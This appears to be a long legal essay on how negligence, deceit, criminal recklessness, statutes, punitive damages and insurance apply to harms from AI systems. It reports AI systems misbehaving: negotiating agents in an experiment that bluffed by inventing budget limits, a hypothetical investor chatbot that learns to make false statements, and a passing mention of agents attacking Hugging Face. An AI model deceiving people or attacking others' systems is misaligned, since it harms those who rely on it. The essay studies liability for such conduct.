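Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges, and orders dwindled. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, about 10 bitcoin for each ether, which was roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2, a trading firm, had made that offer through its own software. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether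 worth about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine relied on the rule that a contract is void if one side knows the other is mistaken about its terms. But the trades took place around midnight, and no human at B2C2 knew about them until the morning.

Four of the five judges looked instead at what the programmer, B2C2's director Maxime Boonen, had known. B2C2's software was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, so it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept the price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake. They considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place.

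Boonen had included the price of 10 bitcoin so that the software could keep running when the exchange had too few other orders, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered forced purchases for borrowers. The majority accepted that his choice was opportunistic but not sinister, and B2C2 won. (They also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.)

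Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought any human would have seen that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 did see it at 6.15 the next morning, when it messaged Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the message little weight because it came after the trades.

The majority's approach works because Boonen chose the number 10 and could explain why. In the Law Commission's example, nobody chose to have investors misled, so a court that asked what the programmers had in mind would find nothing relevant. The same problem can arise with deterministic software, because a trained model can give the same answer to the same question every time and still follow a rule that nobody wrote.

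The part of the test about later knowledge is easier to apply to such systems. A company that discovers its system is misleading investors and leaves it running cannot rely on having been innocent at launch. The Singapore Court of Appeal also treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as knowledge. But a company that checks its system too rarely has only been careless.

### Deceit by chatbot

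English law raises the same problem in deceit, the civil wrong of causing loss by a dishonest statement. Freshfields quote the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a chatbot's false statement could amount to deceit only if somebody who built or used the chatbot meant it to say something false, or was reckless about whether its answer was true. That person must also have intended somebody to act on the statement.

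Recklessness has a narrow meaning in the law of deceit. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. They assumed the government's consent was a formality, but the government refused it for most of the line. The House of Lords held that the directors were not liable for deceit because they had honestly believed what they said, even if they had no good reason to believe it. A company that honestly believes its chatbot is accurate therefore has a good defence to a claim of deceit, even if it never tested the chatbot.

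Autonomous systems leave a smaller gap in the law on misrepresentation than Young suggests in *When chatbots mislead*. Young argues that this law depends on human intention and agency, and that autonomous systems challenge both. But under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party whose false statement persuades another to make a contract with it must generally pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Investors who signed agreements with the Law Commission's imaginary company could probably use this rule without proving that anybody lied, provided the court treated the messages as the company's own. Somebody who read the same false statements and bought shares from a stranger could not use it, and would have to prove negligence or deceit.

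### Risky agents without intentions

A court could ask whether deploying the system was reasonable, rather than look for a guilty mind. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, proposed this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They see AI programs as agents that have no intentions but create risks for other people. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) says Ayres and Balkin identify two ways in which the law already deals with actors without intentions. It can ascribe an intention to them, or it can hold them to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. For AI, the people and companies behind the program would have to meet the standard.

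Judge Learned Hand, who ruled on the tugs without working radios, offered a way to calculate what is reasonable in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. If the precaution prevents only some of the harm, its cost should be compared with the harm it would prevent.

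Suppose the company's system sends investors 100,000 messages a year, and one in 10,000 contains a false statement that costs somebody £20,000. The expected loss is 10 × £20,000, or £200,000 a year. A program that checks each message against the company's official figures would cost £50,000 and catch six of the ten false statements, preventing losses of £120,000, so leaving it out would be careless. Paying staff to read every message as well would cost £300,000 and save at most the remaining £80,000, so the company doesn't have to do it. Neither conclusion requires knowing why the system made false statements or what anyone at the company wanted.

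The calculation leaves four investors a year with a loss and no claim in negligence. It also gives the same result for a company that failed to notice the false statements and one that noticed them but kept quiet because they increased sales, since both left out the same £50,000 precaution. Fraud law exists largely to distinguish between two such companies.

Some wrongs are also hard to define without intent. A cancelled order harms nobody by itself, and a rule against all cancelled orders would stop ordinary trading. Legislators can solve this by describing the effect they want to prevent. Under the UK's civil rules on market abuse, the regulator can penalise traders whose orders give misleading signals about supply or price, generally without proving that they meant to mislead anyone. But Parliament kept a mental element for the crime of creating a misleading impression, which carries up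 to ten years in prison.

Ayres and Balkin apply their argument to defamation, where American public figures must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The rule keeps the fear of lawsuits from driving people out of public debate, and Ayres and Balkin point out that a chatbot cannot feel that fear. But dropping the rule would not always help the victim. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that somebody had accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia judge dismissed the claim in 2025 because she found no evidence that OpenAI had known of the falsehood or been reckless. She also found that Walters had not shown negligence, so he would have lost under the ordinary standard of care too.

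### Reading intent from behaviour

Judges cannot observe a person's intent directly, so they infer it from what the person does. Some writers would apply the same method to machines. Ashton (2020), in *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law*, gives a mathematical version in which a system directly intends a result if its action foreseeably causes that result and the system aims for it. Many systems learn a value function, which estimates the future reward from each situation, and Ashton uses this estimate as evidence of what the system aims for.

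In his example, a delivery drone crosses a small city of three squares by three, from one corner to the opposite one. It is a crime to fly over the middle square intentionally. The drone loses one point for each unit of distance, so it loses 2√2 points (about 2.8) on the direct route through the middle and 1 + √2 + 1 points (about 3.4) on the shortest route around it. If the drone flies over the middle and its value function at the start was −2.8, it planned to do so. If the value was −3.4, the drone had planned to go around and the wind must have blown it off course.

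Ashton also adapts oblique intent from *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case. A jury may find that a defendant intended death or serious injury that he did not want if he knew that it was virtually certain to result from his act. By analogy, a drone that takes a route past a skyscraper obliquely intends to fly close to the building if it knows that the route makes this almost certain. A drone with no information about skyscrapers would not have this intent. Ashton warns that some designs might never count as intending to break any law, which could protect their owners from prosecution. Companies would then have a reason to buy drones with less information. His method is also difficult to use on a chatbot, which usually has no value function for an expert to inspect.

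Gervais and Nay argue that the law has always used intent to allocate responsibility, not to describe what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced a man's agreement to sell his farm, although he said he had signed it as a joke, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also attribute intent to companies. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold the humans and companies behind it responsible.

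They support this with two experiments, which an AI coding agent largely designed and ran. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a web server while faults such as missing software and blocked files kept appearing. It changed its methods but never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In 100 negotiations over a software licence, two agents always reached agreement. They also bluffed without being told to, for instance by inventing budget limits.

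The server experiment is weak evidence of intent because an agent that keeps trying to build a server is doing what its user asked, and even a thermostat sticks to its goal. The bluffing is more relevant to fraud because the agents chose that method themselves. It matters most as a warning to companies, which will find it harder to say that they never expected a negotiating agent to make things up.

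Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors:

- how far the system acted on its own initiative;
- whether it pursued its goal despite obstacles;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- how opaque it is;
- how risky the setting was.

Only the first two are evidence of purpose. A system is not more purposeful because nobody can explain it or because it is used in a hospital. Opacity and risk are reasons to make somebody pay damages, and a court could act on them openly by imposing strict liability.

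The better argument for attributing a system's apparent intent to the firm that uses it comes from how the law treats human staff. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitor's clerk tricked a widow into signing her property over to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable for his fraud although his employer was innocent. A firm that replaced a dishonest clerk with a system that made the same false statements would escape this rule unless the law attributed the system's apparent intent to the firm. The drawback is that a company that tested its system carefully and trusted it could have to pay as though somebody had committed fraud.

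In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use a system's behaviour more cautiously, as evidence about the people who made and used it. They treat its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for care. Suppose an expert found that the investor system made false statements whenever this raised the number of signed agreements. That would not prove fraud, but a court could then ask who had chosen to reward the system for signatures and whether they had included any penalty for lying.

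### Criminal liability

These approaches work less well in criminal law. A civil court can make an innocent company pay because somebody has to bear the loss, but a conviction also condemns the defendant and can lead to prison. Gervais and Nay accept this and would ask whether the people who deployed an AI system were reckless, meaning they knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and took it anyway. They would not treat the system itself as guilty of anything.

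English law has a similar requirement. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, and the fire spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their arson convictions because the boys had not realised that the building might burn. Recklessness required them to have been aware of the risk, even if it would have been obvious to an adult.

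The Law Commission thinks recklessness may be difficult to prove against the company whose system misled investors. The company knew the system was writing to people but did not know about any particular statement. It may not have foreseen that the system would learn to make false statements, or may have thought this very unlikely. Even if it knew of the risk, taking it may have been reasonable given how the company had developed and tested the system.

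These obstacles will shrink as evidence accumulates. A manager who deploys a sales agent today would struggle to persuade a jury that he didn't know such systems sometimes say false things. Gervais and Nay add that courts may infer knowledge if someone deliberately avoids testing a system. The prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that taking the risk was unreasonable, and a company with extensive test results will often be able to raise a doubt. Acquittal seems right if the company took real care.

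The law could also punish people for creating a danger, whether or not anyone intended harm, an option Gervais and Nay support for high-risk uses. Britain already has an offence of this kind for physical safety. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer must protect members of the public from risks created by its business, so far as is reasonably practicable. The prosecution must prove that a risk existed, and the employer must then prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. The courier firm in the delivery robot case could be prosecuted under this Act without anyone proving what its managers knew. The usual penalty for a company is a fine.

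The 1974 Act protects people's health and safety but not their savings, so it would not apply to the company that misled investors. English courts cannot extend it by analogy as they extended *Donoghue*. In *R v Jones* (2006), the House of Lords confirmed that judges no longer have the power to create crimes, so only Parliament could create a similar offence for financial harm.

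## Whether case-by-case law comes in time and covers very large harms

The fifth premise of the existing-law argument is that judges deciding real cases make fewer mistakes than legislators trying to forecast technology. Even if this is true, judges can develop the law only when disputes reach them, and many never do. Some harms would also be so large that no defendant could pay for them, however well the judge decided the case.

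### Disputes that never become precedents

*Donoghue* might easily never have reached the House of Lords. Mrs Donoghue was so poor that the judges let her appeal as a pauper, without giving the usual security for her opponent's costs. Her solicitor, Walter Leechman, took her case although he had just lost a similar one about a mouse in ginger beer. After the House of Lords ruled on the law, the parties settled, reportedly for £200, so no court decided whether there was a snail in the bottle. If Stevenson had settled a few years earlier, the rule would have had to wait for another case.

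In England, a £15,000 claim by the cyclist in the delivery robot case would start in the County Court, whose decisions do not bind other courts. Setting a precedent would require an appeal, and a courier firm that lost might prefer to pay the £15,000.

Most claims settle because trials are expensive. Suppose a claimant suing a firm has a 60 per cent chance of winning £100,000, and a trial would cost each side £30,000 that it could not recover from the other. On average, she would gain £30,000 by going to trial (£60,000 − £30,000), and the firm would lose £90,000 (£60,000 + £30,000). Any settlement between those amounts leaves both better off.

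A firm that faces many similar claims has a further reason to settle. If losing a £100,000 claim would set a precedent that added £10,000 to the cost of each of 50 other claims, the precedent would cost the firm £500,000. At a 60 per cent chance of losing, the expected cost of the precedent is £300,000, so the firm would pay up to £390,000 to settle the claim. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that organisations which are often in court can settle the cases likely to produce bad rules for them and fight the ones likely to produce good rules. The resulting precedents are therefore not a representative sample of the disputes.

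Character Technologies, its founders and Google settled *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's lawsuit over a boy's suicide, in January 2026, along with four other cases, according to Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability. Garcia may well have been right to settle, but later claimants can cite only a trial judge's preliminary ruling from the case, which other judges do not have to follow. Settlement was not inevitable, and Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasts the chatbot companies with social media companies that chose to fight in court.

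Arbitration removes other disputes from the courts. The parties agree to let a private arbitrator decide, usually in confidence, and the decision binds nobody else. Many American companies put an arbitration clause in their standard terms. In 2024 a New Jersey appeal court held that a couple badly hurt in an Uber crash had to go to arbitration because someone had accepted Uber's terms on the wife's phone. The couple said their daughter had accepted them while ordering food.

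The cyclist has no contract with either company, so no such clause binds her. But the courier firm and the developer could agree to arbitrate any dispute over which of them bears the loss. If companies in a supply chain often do this, much of the law on how they share liability will develop in private rulings that outsiders cannot read. Lord Thomas, then the most senior judge in England and Wales, warned in 2016 that arbitration was already holding back the development of commercial law.

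### Counting the cases

Few American courts had ruled on injuries caused by AI when Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, and Neel Guha, a law and computer science student there, looked for such cases. For *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), they reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software. Some of those decisions involved ordinary software rather than AI, and some had nothing to do with healthcare, so fewer than 51 concerned medical AI.

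Claimants often lost because they could show that the software had made an error but not which design flaw had caused it. A contract can also affect the result, as in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023). A heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence agreement made the doctors responsible for the final decision.

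Mello and Guha also found that courts do not seem to distinguish AI from older software. Defenders of existing law could welcome this, since judges already have some precedents to use. But a ruling about a badly designed software menu may be a poor guide in a case about a model whose output its own developer cannot explain.

Courts have issued more rulings since the review, which appeared before Garcia sued. But lawsuits over deaths still produce few binding decisions. Elaine Herzberg's family settled its claim over her death, the parties in *Garcia* also settled, and the appeal in *Benavides v. Tesla* is still pending more than seven years after the crash.

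### Dickinson's case against early statutes

Dickinson accepts that courts are slow, but thinks legislators do more damage by acting too early. He relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and that no central authority can collect it. To write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would have to understand sensors and machine learning, and know how much risk people in different places would accept for a more convenient journey. Dickinson doubts that legislators can predict the effects of a new AI tool when researchers who have studied moderate drinking for decades still disagree about whether it is harmful.

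Judges also lack this scattered knowledge. A judge who decides how much testing a delivery robot needs hears from the two parties and their experts, but not from every town where such robots operate. This matters little if her decision covers only one accident, but it matters more if the decision becomes the standard for every delivery firm.

Dickinson also worries about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In 2018 California's legislature hurriedly passed a privacy law to head off a proposal that a property developer was paying to put before voters. Lobbyists and industry insiders supplied some of the wording and softened the law's requirements, and large companies could more easily afford to comply than small ones. This is good evidence that companies influence statutes. But Dickinson accepts that the law meaningfully expanded people's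 rights, so the example doesn't show that Californians would have been better off without it. Large companies also influence case law by choosing which claims to settle.

Statutes are also hard to update. Dickinson therefore prefers general standards that courts can adapt, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, to precise rules, such as a speed limit. He mentions in a footnote that Montana used a standard for speeding from 1995 to 1998. The state's highest court struck it down, in the case of a man stopped at 85 mph, because drivers could not tell which speeds were legal. Engineers who program a self-driving car need to know which speeds are legal even more than human drivers do.

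His main example of a bad technology statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to deal with hackers. The Act made it a crime to use a computer without authorisation or to "exceed authorized access", and in 1996 Congress extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. As computers spread through offices, an employee who checked her personal email against company policy could arguably have committed a federal crime. Companies used the Act in ordinary business disputes, and prosecutors could choose whom to charge.

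The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a number-plate database for private reasons, against his department's rules. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to see the records whatever his purpose.

The Act aged badly mostly because of a general phrase, "exceeds authorized access", and not because it was too specific. Dickinson usually trusts courts to interpret phrases of this kind, but federal appeal courts disagreed about this one for years. His example therefore shows how slowly courts can settle the meaning of general words.

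Doing without a statute would have caused a different problem, because English judges could not create a crime of hacking. In *R v Gold* (1988), two men had broken into a British computer network and reached the Duke of Edinburgh's electronic mailbox. Prosecutors could find no better charge than forgery, and the House of Lords held that the men had not committed it. Parliament therefore made hacking a crime in the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

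### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain also chose to legislate for self-driving cars rather than leave them to the courts. At the government's request, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission reviewed the law. They held three consultations between 2018 and 2020 and received 404 written responses, including many from groups representing cyclists, pedestrians and horse riders. A court would rarely hear from so many people, so consultation partly answers Hayek's objection. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024.

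Traffic law mostly holds the driver responsible for how a car behaves. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, explains why this no longer works when a car drives itself. Like Herbosch, the Commissions pointed out that people are bad at watching a machine do a task, and they thought it wrong to blame somebody for missing a danger while doing so. They wanted a clear legal line between cars that help a driver and cars that drive themselves, and new roles for the people and companies responsible for self-driving cars.

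| Role | Who has it | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The manufacturer or software developer that puts the car forward for approval | How the car drives, and giving regulators the safety information they need |
| User-in-charge | The person in the driving seat while the car drives itself | Insurance, seat belts and loads, and taking over when the car asks |
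| No-user-in-charge operator | A licensed company that oversees cars needing nobody at the controls | Knowing where the cars are, maintaining them and responding to problems |

While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge cannot be guilty of offences such as dangerous driving or running a red light. She must stay awake and take over if the car gives a clear, timely warning. The Commissions mention research suggesting that ten seconds' warning may be enough, but say the right time depends on many factors. If the car breaks a traffic rule, a regulator can penalise the authorised self-driving entity or order it to fix the problem.

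The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold or misrepresent important safety information. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) explthe Act does this because the Commissions had found gaps in the existing law on fraud, corporate manslaughter, and health and safety.

Courts could not have made most of these changes, because a judge cannot set up a licensing scheme, create a crime or excuse a whole class of people from offences that Parliament has defined. But the Act relies heavily on older ideas. Its safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is close to the existing standard for dangerous driving. The Commissions also thought that existing law was probably sufficient for self-driving vehicles in ports, quarries and other places closed to the public. Their review therefore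 supports the moderate version of the existing-law argument better than it supports Dickinson's position or the case for a separate body of law for all autonomous systems.

Parliament tried to avoid fixing today's technology in the Act. Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?* says the government deliberately left key details to later regulations, which ministers can change more easily. This has delayed the scheme. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), most of the part on permits for driverless taxis and buses took effect on 15 May 2026, and restrictions on calling a car "self-driving" in advertisements begin on 7 January 2027. Ministers cannot authorise any car under the Act until the safety principles take effect, and the consultation on a draft closed only in September. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated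 vehicles*, CMS expects the whole scheme to be working in the second half of 2027.

The insurance scheme that Parliament created in 2018 has not helped anybody yet. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had still not listed any vehicle as able to drive itself.

London's first robotaxis operate under older law. On 3 September 2026, Uber and Wayve, a British company that develops self-driving software, began carrying paying passengers in cars licensed as private hire vehicles. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that a licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel and remain legally responsible for the journey. At that time, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the new permit process.

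The British scheme will have taken about nine years from the first consultation to full operation, so legislation is no faster than the litigation in *Benavides*. But a statute can apply to every company from the day it takes effect, without first needing an injured person who refuses to settle. Until then, existing law applies, as it does now for the Uber passengers.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

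A slow court can still compensate victims if the defendant has enough money. Suppose, however, that a developer with assets of $1 billion plans to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. Even if the developer is strictly liable, it can lose only what it owns:

expected harm = 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

expected payment = 1/1,000 × $1 billion = $1 million

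A precaution that costs $10 million and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $500,000. A developer that cared only about money would not pay for it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell.

*Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a Noema essay by Gabriel Weil of Touro University, adds that a company has no financial reason to care whether a harm gets worse once the damages would bankrupt it. In the essay's example, a precaution that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save the developer nothing.

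Strict liability can even give the developer less reason to take a precaution than negligence does here. If the precaution costs $800,000, the developer won't take it under strict liability, because doing so still saves only $500,000. Under negligence, a developer that takes proper care owes nothing after an accident, so taking the precaution saves the whole $1 million. Negligence has this advantage only if a court could later identify the missing precaution, and under either rule the developer would still skip a precaution that costs $10 million.

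Real developers have other reasons to be careful. Their managers would not want to kill people, go to prison or die in a catastrophe themselves. Some developers are also worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so they have far more to lose than the one in the example. But the damages from a catastrophe could still exceed their assets, and a company can reduce what it has to lose by putting a risky project in a subsidiary.

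### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for, and the accident suggests that the system could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be a natural candidate. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

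Suppose the flaw that could cause the $1 trillion catastrophe also has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $5 million. To make the developer expect to pay $1 billion, the court would have to award 20 × $1 billion, or $20 billion, after the smaller accident. That award would bankrupt the developer, which has only $1 billion, but a 1 in 20 chance of losing $1 billion is still an expected loss of $50 million. If the $10 million precaution halves the chance of the smaller accident as well, it cuts that expected loss by about $25 million, so the developer will pay for it. The proposal works in this case even though the developer cannot pay the full award.

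American courts might refuse to award punitive damages of $20 billion, which would be 4,000 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned punitive damages of $145 million where the compensation was $1 million, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But *TXO* concerned a fraud over oil and gas rights, and the Court was not comparing the award to an unprecedented catastrophe.

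The court would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was. If the true chance was 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the correct award would fall from $20 billion to $200 million. Experts could easily disagree by that much, and no accident records would show who was right.

Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The developer could spend $10 million on a filter that halved the chance of the $5 million accident but left the larger flaw in place, and still save about $25 million. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger. He would have courts award the highest damages where preventing the smaller harm would also most reduce the larger risk. This is the right principle, but courts would also have to estimate how much preventing the smaller harm reduces the larger risk.

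Weil also accepts that some catastrophes might come without any smaller accident first, in which case no court would have a chance to award the damages. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that liability cannot deal well with races between companies. If one company's progress leads its rivals to take less care, a court could not sensibly hold that company liable for what the rivals do.

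### Compulsory insurance

Liability insurance can cover damages larger than a company's own assets. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's plan to require developers to carry it, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. If the developer in the example had to insure for $20 billion, its insurer would have a 1 in 20 chance of paying that sum and would charge at least $1 billion. A precaution that halved the risk would cut the premium by about $500 million, which equals the expected harm it would prevent.

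This result depends on the insurer knowing the risk. Car insurers can set prices because they have records of millions of crashes, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes. One flaw in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims on the same day, and insurers cope badly with losses that happen at once. They might refuse to offer cover, and then a requirement to buy it would amount to a ban. Small developers would find it hardest to pay, and Dickinson fears the same effect from rules that suit large companies. California also forbids companies to insure against punitive damages, so its legislature would have to change the law before Weil's two measures could work together there.

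Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, and since 1975 they have also had to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. But the Act limits their total liability and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further losses. The United States therefore also requires operators to get a licence before they can run a reactor, rather than relying on insurance alone to keep reactors safe.

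### Rules before release

In a 1984 article, Shavell compared liability after an accident with safety rules that apply beforehand. Liability works better when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and it usually costs less to run, because courts act only when something goes wrong. Safety rules work better when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably not be sued. These considerations conflict for catastrophic risks from AI, because developers know more about their models than any regulator does but could not pay for a catastrophe.

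Dickinson argues that the law should let people try new technology and respond when it causes injury. He objects to requiring permission first because established companies can get it more easily than new ones, and because he expects regulators to be too cautious. The US Food and Drug Administration gets the blame if it approves a drug that kills people, but hardly anyone notices the patients who die while it delays a good one. This objection is persuasive for ordinary products but weaker for a catastrophe, because he relies on compensation after the event, and there would not be enough money to pay it.

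Regulators have trouble judging safety in advance too. In London, companies that want to run driverless taxis rely on safety studies from American cities. The London Assembly Transport Committee, in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), doubts that the results will hold on London's more complex roads. A city can reduce this problem by starting with a few cars and a driver in each, but a developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download cannot take them back if the tests missed something.

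Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate the most advanced AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Conn (2016), in *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?*, quotes the American lawyer Matt Scherer, who thought licensing and tort liability both seemed "particularly unsuited" to autonomous machines, partly because people in many places might contribute to one system. This is now less of an obstacle for the most advanced models, because a few large companies build them and regulators know where to find those companies.

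The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats it as uncertain whether existing liability law is fit for harm from AI. Governments can act before this is settled by combining approval in advance with liability afterwards. Britain plans to do this for self-driving cars by requiring approval before they drive themselves and making insurers pay if they crash. This would be harder for advanced AI models, because they could cause more harm than insurers can afford to cover, and regulators lack a benchmark like the human driver to compare them with.
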